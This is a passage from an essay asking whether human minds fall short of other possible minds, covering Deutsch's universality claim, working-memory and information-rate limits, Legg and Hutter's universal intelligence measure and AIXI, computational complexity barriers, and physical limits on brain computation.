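2. Any other thinking being, however strange, is also a physical computer, so its thinking is a program too.
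3. People can add speed and memory, at first with pencils and computers and perhaps one day with hardware attached to the brain.
4. So no being can have a thought that a person couldn't also have.

He gives the same answer about feelings. If someone lacked the part of the brain needed for love, an artificial device could replace it by sending the same signals to the rest of the brain.

The first three steps are about hardware and are fairly strong. The fourth also requires the right software. A laptop can run a chess program, but it can't play chess until someone installs one. Nobody installs new theories in people, so we have to learn them or think of them ourselves.

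Deutsch supports this half of the argument differently, by saying that if we couldn't understand something even with the help of computers, part of the world would be inexplicable. He considers this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural" (*The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*). But something can have a perfectly natural explanation that a particular mind can't grasp. Prime numbers aren't supernatural just because rats don't understand them. Deutsch would reply that the ability to explain came in a single jump, so people can explain everything while rats explain nothing. He knows of no plausible argument for levels in between, but that isn't evidence that there are none.

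One of his own examples makes the difficulty worse. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have good enough hardware to understand quantum theory, yet no ape ever will. Human brains could likewise be able to run a program that understands some other mind's ideas, even though people have no way of acquiring it.

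Patel's objection was based on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, barring brain damage, if they had the right background knowledge and wanted to learn it. His claim is hard to test, since any failure to learn could be due to a lack of interest or preparation. But Patel's objection doesn't refute universality either. If some people's brains make them learn more slowly, that could be a difference in speed and memory, which Deutsch allows for.

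### Following rules without understanding them

The gap between running a program and understanding it is easy to see with pencil and paper. Suppose we give these instructions to a child who can double and subtract:

- Pick an odd number above 1, such as 13, and write down 1.
- Double the last number you wrote. If the result is 13 or more, take away 13. Write down what you get.
- Do this 12 times, which is one less than the number you picked.
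- If you finish on 1, put your number in the left-hand pile. Otherwise, put it in the right-hand pile.

For 13, the child writes 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7, 1, so 13 goes on the left. For 15, fourteen doublings end on 4, so 15 goes on the right. Among the odd numbers up to 339, the method puts all the primes on the left and the rest on the right. Its first mistake is 341, which ends on 1 and so goes on the left, even though it is 11 × 31.

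The child has sorted the primes from the other numbers without knowing what a prime is. Nothing on the paper explains why the method works, and the child would have no reason to suspect 341. With more paper and time, the child could make longer lists, but would not gain this understanding.

Someone who simulated a superior mind by hand would have the same problem. Suppose the mind has as many connections as a human brain, about 10^14, and each connection needs one sum per second of thought. If each sum took ten seconds, one second of the mind's thinking would take about 32 million years to work out. The person would then have a complete record of a thought but might have no idea what it was about.

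One could say that the person, the rules and the paper together understand the thought. A commenter in the online discussion makes this point by comparing the case to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. If anything there understands Chinese, it isn't the person. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I", but Einstein, unlike the person in the room, could read what he had written and reason further with it.

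Another commenter defends Deutsch by saying that he never equated explaining with computing. This seems fair, since he treats hardware and software separately. But then the theory of universal computers doesn't show that people are universal explainers, so that claim needs its own support.

### A few things at once

Deutsch may also concede a lot by making an exception for "speed and memory", because human working memory is tiny. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits and AI, recounts that the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, give or take two. Many psychologists now put it at about four.

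People get around this by grouping things. An experienced chess player can see a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one item, and a mathematician can use a theorem without thinking about its proof. Grouping works well when the parts of a group belong together and the rest of the problem doesn't depend on the details inside, but badly when everything affects everything else. If each of ten yes-or-no factors changes the effect of all the others, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. A person can write them all down but still think about only a few at a time.

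Boudry gives the climate as a real example. No scientist could picture all of its interlocking processes at once, so researchers use mathematical models and computers. They may understand each process well and still need the computer to find out what the processes do together. Boudry counts this as an extension of the mind. Whether he is right hardly matters for predicting the weather in 2050, but it matters more for deciding whether anyone understands the climate as a whole. Mathematicians face the same question about understanding when an AI system produces a proof that they can check without seeing why it works.

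Deutsch could avoid this problem by proposing that memory be added to the brain itself, so that someone could hold 1,000 things in mind. One commenter accepts that a person whose brain gradually gained new hardware might come to understand anything, but adds that this future self might be unable to explain it to the present one, much as an adult can't explain semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten. So Chomsky could be right about people as they are now even if Deutsch is right about what they might become.

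### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people take in and use information. They measured information in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For each task, they counted the different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that made no difference, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

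A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. Because English is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit on average, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second. To rule out slow fingers as the reason for this low rate, Zheng and Meister studied people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second.

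| Task | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising a long string of ones and zeros | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 is therefore rough, and people do some tasks at several times that rate. But the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so a factor of five makes little difference to the contrast.

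The estimate leaves out the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Carl Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for understanding a theory.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that the estimate counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task, and a few words can call up a great deal that speaker and listener already know. It is still unknown whether people also have a faster inner stream of ideas that never affects behaviour.

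Taking in information slowly doesn't necessarily put an idea out of reach. A 300-page book contains perhaps 600,000 letters, so at one bit per letter and 10 bits per second, someone could read it in about 17 hours. Learning general relativity from a textbook takes far longer than that, so for most people the speed of intake probably isn't the main obstacle. In 100 years without sleep, a person could take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or about 50,000 books. An explanation longer than that would be beyond any single unaided person. Zheng and Meister estimate that describing the strengths of all the synapses in a brain would take up to 5 × 10^14 bits, and reading a list that long would take about 1.6 million years.

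Good explanations are usually much shorter than the things they explain, though. People can learn relativity without knowing the state of Einstein's synapses. So granting "enough time" is a small concession if an idea has a short explanation, but an enormous one if it doesn't.

### Bigger brains and shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, has a theory about which things have short explanations. His 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* starts from what he calls computational irreducibility. Many systems follow simple rules, but there is no general shortcut for predicting what they will do, so we have to run the rules step by step.

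The doubling game with 13 has a shortcut because the numbers repeat every 12 steps. A million is 12 × 83,333 + 4, so anyone who notices the repetition can skip 999,996 doublings and do only four, which give 3. An irreducible system has no general shortcut like this. But Wolfram argues that every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", where some feature of its behaviour is regular enough to predict without working through every step.

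On this view, brains survive by finding and using such pockets. A concept such as "rock" covers countless patterns of light and lets us predict what will happen if we kick one. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that this number may reflect the size of our brains. Through science we find more pockets, and through abstraction we link them, as when we group lions and tigers as "big cats".

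A larger brain with the same general design could hold more concepts, perhaps millions, and more items in working memory. It could say in one word what takes us a phrase, and follow sentences with more deeply nested clauses. It might control machines with too many moving parts for us. People learned to fly helicopters, for example, but couldn't manage quadcopters until computers handled most of the control. It could also connect fields that no single person has time to learn. Wolfram expects it to "reach further" in abstraction. He compares a person listening to such a mind to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only the occasional "sit" or "fetch".

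Yet he mostly doesn't expect a new kind of thought. In his experience, higher abstractions rarely feel different in structure once he understands them, and the same patterns of reasoning apply to new material. This evidence is limited because he can only report on abstractions that a human brain managed to understand, and he may never have grasped any that were truly different. He does mention one candidate, combinators, which are a way of writing every computation with a few abstract symbols. They are almost impossible for most people to follow, but he suspects that no brain-like system, however large, could follow them.

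The essay is speculation, based largely on his decades of designing a programming language, and it fully supports neither side. If some networks of ideas are too large for a human brain to find its way through, Deutsch is wrong about people without added hardware. But a limit of size isn't quite what McGinn had in mind, since a bigger brain of the same kind could get past it. Irreducibility doesn't support McGinn either, because it limits every finite mind. Deutsch could also say that where no shortcut exists, there is no further explanation to miss.

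Wolfram thinks a larger change would come from a different architecture. Human brains seem to follow one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest this is because brains first evolved to steer a body, which can go in only one direction at a time. Wolfram imagines a mind whose thoughts branch and merge, forming "a graph of thoughts" instead of a single stream. A person could perhaps follow each branch separately, but not the whole graph at once. Wolfram doesn't think adding neurons to a human brain would be enough to make this possible.

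## Is there a scale of intelligence, and does it have a top?

To say that brains fall short of other minds in ability, we need a way to compare them. This is easy for a single task such as chess, where a program that always beats grandmasters is better than they are. Comparing general ability is much harder, because an octopus, a mathematician and a search engine are good at different things. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to put every possible agent on a single scale.

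### One score for every agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews the definitions that psychologists had proposed, concludes that intelligence is how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this into a formula.

An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent can't do better than always guessing one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

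The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments (those that a program could simulate) whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program for it.
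- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58.

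The scale ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and one that also remembers its last two moves scores higher still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores below the agent with the table, because it can only play chess and chess has a small weight. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits longer than the one for the coin game, the weight of chess is 2^1,000 times smaller. Surgery presumably needs a longer program than chess, so being a brilliant surgeon adds almost nothing to a score by itself. This is one reason to doubt that the scale measures what most people care about.

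### Predicting with every program at once

To score highly, an agent has to work out which environment it is in. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to do this in 1964. His method takes every program that could have produced the data so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and combines their predictions of what comes next.

Suppose that only three programs could be producing a string of bits:

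| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat 0 | 0000000… | 8 bits | 1/256 |
| Repeat 01 | 0101010… | 10 bits | 1/1,024 |
| Write 0101, then repeat 1 | 0101111… | 12 bits | 1/4,096 |

The weights are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1. All three programs output 0 first. "Repeat 0" has 16/21 of the total weight, so the method gives a 76 per cent chance that the second bit is also 0. If it is 1, "repeat 0" is ruled out. The other two programs output the same third and fourth bits. On the fifth bit, "repeat 01" predicts 0 and has four times the weight of the other program, so the method gives an 80 per cent chance of 0. If that bit is 1, only the 12-bit program is left, and the method makes no more mistakes.

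It would then have made two mistakes. The full method uses infinitely many programs, but it can still make only a limited number of mistakes. Whenever it predicts wrongly, the programs that made that prediction held at least half of the remaining weight, and they all drop out. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below the weight of the true program, 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times. If a 12-bit program produces the sequence, the method makes at most 12 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

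### The agent at the top

AIXI adds planning to Solomonoff's method. It starts with every computable environment, weighted as in the formula, and updates the weights as observations come in. At each step, it calculates the reward each possible plan would bring in each environment, averages these rewards using the weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. The score is the same weighted average, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

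This scale therefore has a top. The top score is finite, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and some give none whatever the agent does. So a "most intelligent possible agent" is at least a coherent idea. But Legg and Hutter derived the score from AIXI's own equations, so AIXI's first place isn't a discovery about intelligence. It also doesn't show how far people fall below the top.

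No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program would eventually do, and no general procedure can work that out. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight, so an agent only needs a table of what AIXI would do in the early steps.

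So for every computable agent, there is another computable agent with a higher score, which means the scale has no top among minds that a computer could run. But this doesn't show that anyone could build the higher-scoring agents. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^100 rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody would know what to write in them.

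### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". This doesn't matter much for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and so at most a fixed number of mistakes. But an agent only learns about the actions it tries, so a bad starting assumption can last forever.

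Leike and Hutter show this by constructing a language in which it takes very few bits to describe a world where any departure from a certain routine leads to "hell", meaning zero reward from then on. Suppose the routine is to sit still, which earns 0.1, and AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that moving leads to hell. The expected reward for moving is then at most 0.01, so AIXI sits still. Sitting still produces no evidence about moving, so AIXI never finds out whether moving really leads to hell.

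A result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid" shows that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the bottom of the scale if we build it with a rigged language and score it with an ordinary one. If we rig the scoring language instead, an agent that does nothing at all can score very close to the top.

Nobody has found a good definition of "natural" that would let us exclude rigged languages, though Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. We could require that a short program be able to translate between the chosen language and a standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. Even a small difference between languages can be disastrous, since the rigged language in the example of sitting still needs only about seven extra bits to run any ordinary program.

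Another possible fix is to make the agent explore. *Universal Intelligence* gave an optimistic account of AIXI's long-run performance, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well, and that adding exploration helps. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that has to take actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which we would hardly expect of the most intelligent agent possible.

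### Why there is no simple recipe

AIXI's definition fits in a few lines, but it has no equally short counterpart that a computer could run, even with unlimited time and memory. Legg proves this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

A predictor that always predicts a repeat of the last bit is wrong every time on the sequence 010101…. Legg shows that every computable predictor has a sequence like this, generated by a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. So for any predictor n bits long, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong and that a program of about n bits can generate. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long itself. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because it is not computable.

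Every computable mind therefore has blind spots, and a more complex mind could cover some of them. But these blind spots may never matter, because Legg also shows that sequences that require a complex predictor take an enormous amount of time to produce. If, from some point on, a program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2^n steps, one short predictor can eventually learn that sequence. That predictor is useless in practice, since it would need around 10^60 steps to guess the 101st bit. Real minds usually struggle because they have too little time or data, and Legg's theorem doesn't account for either.

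He also shows that beyond a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working within a given set of axioms can't prove that a predictor is this powerful, even if it is. They could still build one and test how well it predicts.

### Where people would be on the scale

Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but say it's hard to know how they would do in others, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms would score about as well.

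We can't calculate the score, because we can't calculate K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as unsuitable for testing real agents directly. A practical test has to use a finite sample of environments, and someone has to choose how to draw it. A person would probably do much worse on problems presented as streams of meaningless symbols than on the same problems presented as pictures. It would be unclear whether the test had measured the person's intelligence or the effect of the presentation.

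So the formula gives a precise meaning to "the most intelligent agent", but it can't show that people are far below it.

### Squirrels and lamp posts

Some people think the idea of a scale is a mistake. In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any of us. The New Atlantis praised the essay for attacking the habit of treating intelligence as a single thing, but Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found the argument unconvincing.

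Kelly partly agrees that brains fall short. He places human intelligence "in the corner somewhere" of the space of possible minds and lists more than two dozen other kinds of minds that might exist. But he expects them to be different from us rather than above us, because any design has to make trade-offs and "you cannot optimize every dimension".

A parody from the same year applies this kind of reasoning to size. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) give seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, volume, weight, or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, the argument goes, so none could be larger overall. They admit in a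 footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

A cargo ship is nevertheless larger than a person. It is taller, wider and heavier, so we don't need to decide how much each of these matters. The same can be true of minds. Suppose three people take tests of arithmetic, navigation and chess:

| | Arithmetic | Navigation | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 5 | 6 | 4 |
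| Bo | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Cy | 9 | 2 | 3 |

Bo beats Ann on every test, so he has the higher average whatever positive weights we give the tests. Whether Cy beats Ann depends on the weights. Mathematicians call this a partial order because only some pairs have a definite order. Kelly is right that intelligence isn't a ladder, but "better than humans" can still have a clear meaning.

The parody doesn't show that such a mind is likely, though. If ten abilities were independent and each comparison were like a coin toss, one mind would beat the other on all ten in only about one of every 512 pairs. With hundreds of abilities, this would essentially never happen. For one mind to be better at everything, something has to raise all its abilities together.

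More speed can improve a mind without making it worse at anything. A sped-up copy of a human brain could do whatever the original could do, and it could wait whenever being slow was an advantage. The first mind on Kelly's own list is "a mind like a human mind, just faster". Tools can also add abilities without taking any away, since a mind that can use a chess program doesn't have to give up anything else to play chess well. Kelly points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But few customers want one machine that does everything, so this may reflect a lack of demand more than a limit on what is possible.

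In one sense, no mind can beat another at everything. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note if the player answers "yes". By the 13th note, any intelligent player will be answering "yes" every time, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, we can design an environment that rewards one and punishes the other. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, "better at everything" can therefore only mean better at everything on some list of tasks that people have reason to care about.

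Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above us, since every physical quantity we know of is finite: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We clearly aren't at the maximum on some of his dimensions, as the squirrel and the calculator show. For reasoning, the answer depends partly on which problems are hard for people in particular and which are hard for any mind.

### Problems that are hard for every mind

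Some problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof is like Legg's argument about predictors. Given any program that is supposed to predict this, we can write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If all minds are physical computers, a superintelligence would have the same limit as we do. But the limit only rules out a method that works for every program, so a better mind could still get the answer for many particular programs that we can't work out.

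Other problems can be solved, but solving them seems to take too long. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, the best methods take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. At a billion steps a second, 60 cities would take about 37 years. A computer a million times faster could manage only 80 cities in the same time. These figures are for methods guaranteed to work on any map, and many real maps are much easier. On the hard ones, even a huge increase in speed makes little difference, and only a better method would help.

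As of early December 2026, nobody knew whether a much better method exists. This is the P versus NP question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. If the answer is no, as most experts expect, some problems with easily checked solutions will be too hard for any computer once they are large enough.

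Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easier. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in the autumn, implies that for many problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP.

In October 2026, one supposed limit turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Researchers widely believed that every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI found a method whose exponent is a constant times n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any such c, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and without the constant, the exponent for a million variables is still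 about 0.97n. The method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

### From 2 to 1.9992

Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two more assumptions, using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude had discovered.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do in the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two towns on a map, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n towns. For decades, people had found only speedups too small to change these exponents, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower them. The new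 algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

In practice, this makes almost no difference. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6 per cent less than n², and the new method's extra overhead could easily cancel out that saving. Even without overhead, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method was twice as fast.

The result also isn't evidence that much faster methods exist. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the old assumption about 3SUM with a new one, that nobody can get the exponent below 1.5. He adds that the new assumption may last only until an AI reaches 1.499999. The result doesn't bear directly on P versus NP either, because problems that can be solved in n² or n³ time already count as easy.

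But it does show that the supposed barriers at 2 and 3 weren't there. The main evidence for them was that many clever people had tried and failed to get past them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Yet the new algorithm modifies one from 1982, so the main ingredients had been available for over forty years. A long record of human failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that no mind could succeed. The case for P ≠ NP is somewhat better, because a fast method for one of the hardest problems in NP would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Gasarch finds this more convincing than the record of failure, and notes that nothing similar supported the assumptions about 3SUM and APSP.

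A small gain on one problem can also lead to gains on others. Researchers had already shown how to turn many other problems into the one that the new algorithm solves, mostly as evidence that this one was hard. Those translations now provide slightly faster methods for all those problems.

### Limits with a proof

Some limits are now proved, rather than inferred from failures to get past them. The determinant of a 2 × 2 grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc. The permanent is the same with a plus sign, ad + bc. For large grids, the determinant is easy to calculate, but the permanent seems to be very hard. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, from November, that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an n × n grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. The proved minimum is still far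 below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known methods need, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

In another case, the best method now exactly matches the proved limit. The method students learn for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, the mathematician Volker Strassen lowered the exponent, and others gradually got it down to just under 2.372. OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October 2026. In late November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

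For this one problem, Kelly's question has a definite answer. We know exactly where the maximum is, and more than fifty years of human work hadn't reached it, though people might have got there eventually and can now study the method and the proof.

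## How close the brain comes to the physical limits of computing

A proof can show that a calculation needs a certain number of steps, but physics sets the minimum energy, time and space each step takes. If the brain already works close to these limits, no other mind could do the same computing with much less energy, time or space. Published estimates put the brain's energy use anywhere from about ten times to about a million times the minimum, mostly because researchers disagree about what to compare the brain with.

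### The cost of erasing a bit

The best-known limit is due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961. It applies to erasing information, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. A memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 in both cases. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards.
2. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules.
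3. The surroundings now have twice as many possible states. Entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so doubling W adds k ln 2.
4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Wiping a one-terabyte drive at this limit would take enough energy to lift a one-milligram grain of sand about two millimetres. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit about fifty years after Landauer's prediction. They tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells created by a laser (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

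Seth Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that only logical operations that lose information must give off this much heat. The physicist John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every operation must. Swapping 0 and 1 need not give off any heat in principle, because the output still determines the input. The operation AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, must give off heat because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

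A machine can avoid using this energy by keeping its inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a machine could do any computation with reversible steps like this. The steps leave extra bits behind, but the machine can copy out its answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns those bits to their starting values without erasing them. This takes extra time or memory, and *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* lists several decades of papers on the trade-off.

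Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for computing without erasing any. Brains and ordinary computers erase bits all the time.

### Seventy million bits per signal

With 20 watts, a device at body temperature can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. In *Brain Efficiency*, the programmer Jacob Cannell (2022) assumes that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses and that each passes on a signal about once every two seconds, which makes about 10^14 synaptic events per second.

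The energy the brain uses per synaptic event could therefore erase about 70 million bits at the physical limit. A synaptic event does more than erase one bit, since the synapse also has to weigh the signal and pass on the result, but it is hard to see how it could involve close to 70 million erasures. Some of the energy also goes to keeping cells alive. This crude comparison puts the brain nearly eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the limit, though the gap depends heavily on how many erasures a synaptic event needs.

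### The ultimate laptop

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. Lloyd shows that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could do at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many slow parts or a few fast ones doesn't change this total.

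The biophysicist Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. The two figures are close, though Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's bound a thousandfold for computers that do many things in parallel, and a billionfold for those that do one thing at a time.

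None of this helps much in working out which minds anyone could build. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is locked up in the mass of its particles, and billions of electrons represent each bit. To reach the limit, a machine would have to use all of that energy for computing. One kilogram holds as much energy as about 21 million tonnes of TNT release when they explode. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits, and he suspects that some of the extreme cases are impossible.

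The bounds are also the same for everything of the same mass. If we count each synaptic event as one operation, a 1.4-kilogram brain falls short of its limit by a factor of about 10^37. A stone or a computer of that mass has the same limit, which is too high to help us compare the three.

### Why neurons can't simply shrink

More useful limits come from the parts that brains are made of. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) explains why brains can't be improved indefinitely by shrinking their neurons. Smaller neurons would let more of them fit into a skull and shorten the distances between them, but only up to a point.

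Neurons produce electrical pulses with ion channels, proteins that act as tiny valves for charged atoms. The channels are so small that the random motion of molecules can open or close them. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but would take more energy to open. Brains instead use large numbers of looser channels, so a random error in one rarely matters. A thinner axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's pulses, has room for fewer channels, so each error matters more.

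The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated how thin an axon can be before false pulses become a serious problem. In axons about 150 to 200 nanometres thick, a single ion channel that opens by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Laughlin concludes that neurons in the cortex use axons close to the physical limit of thinness.

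Making axons thicker doesn't help much either. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its pulses only about 40 per cent faster. To double the speed, an axon would have to be about four times as wide, using four times the energy and taking up 16 times the volume. Communication already uses about 80 per cent of the human cortex's energy. This probably helps explain why Romero-Santiago and colleagues found mostly slow connections and only a few fast ones in their 2026 recordings from inside human brains.

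Adding more neurons also causes a problem, because wiring takes up a growing share of the volume as brains get larger. If the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain grew fast enough to keep them equally well connected, it would push the halves apart and lengthen every other path. In most mammals, the neurons also get larger. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. Primate neurons hardly grow as the brain does, which is how people fit roughly as many into 1.4 kilograms.

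Brains may also lose ability if they keep their wiring too short. Two studies from 2009 found that people with more direct connections between brain areas tended to have higher IQs or better working memories. One study had only 29 participants, and neither shows that the connections caused the difference, but both fit the idea that long connections are useful even though they take more resources.

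Laughlin doubts that these problems amount to a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each extra neuron or faster axon bringing less benefit for the resources it uses. Most of the limits apply to ion channels in watery cells rather than to minds in general. A metal wire, for example, has no channels that could open by accident. Engineers have a similar problem with very small transistors, where a single misplaced atom can change how the device behaves, but they can switch to another technology, which evolution can't easily do.

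#### Running the same brain faster

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. Cannell thinks brains are slow mainly to save energy. If each synaptic event uses the same energy however fast the brain runs, a brain that ran a thousand times faster would use a thousand times the power, or 20 kilowatts. No animal could eat enough to power such a brain, but a building can easily supply that much electricity.

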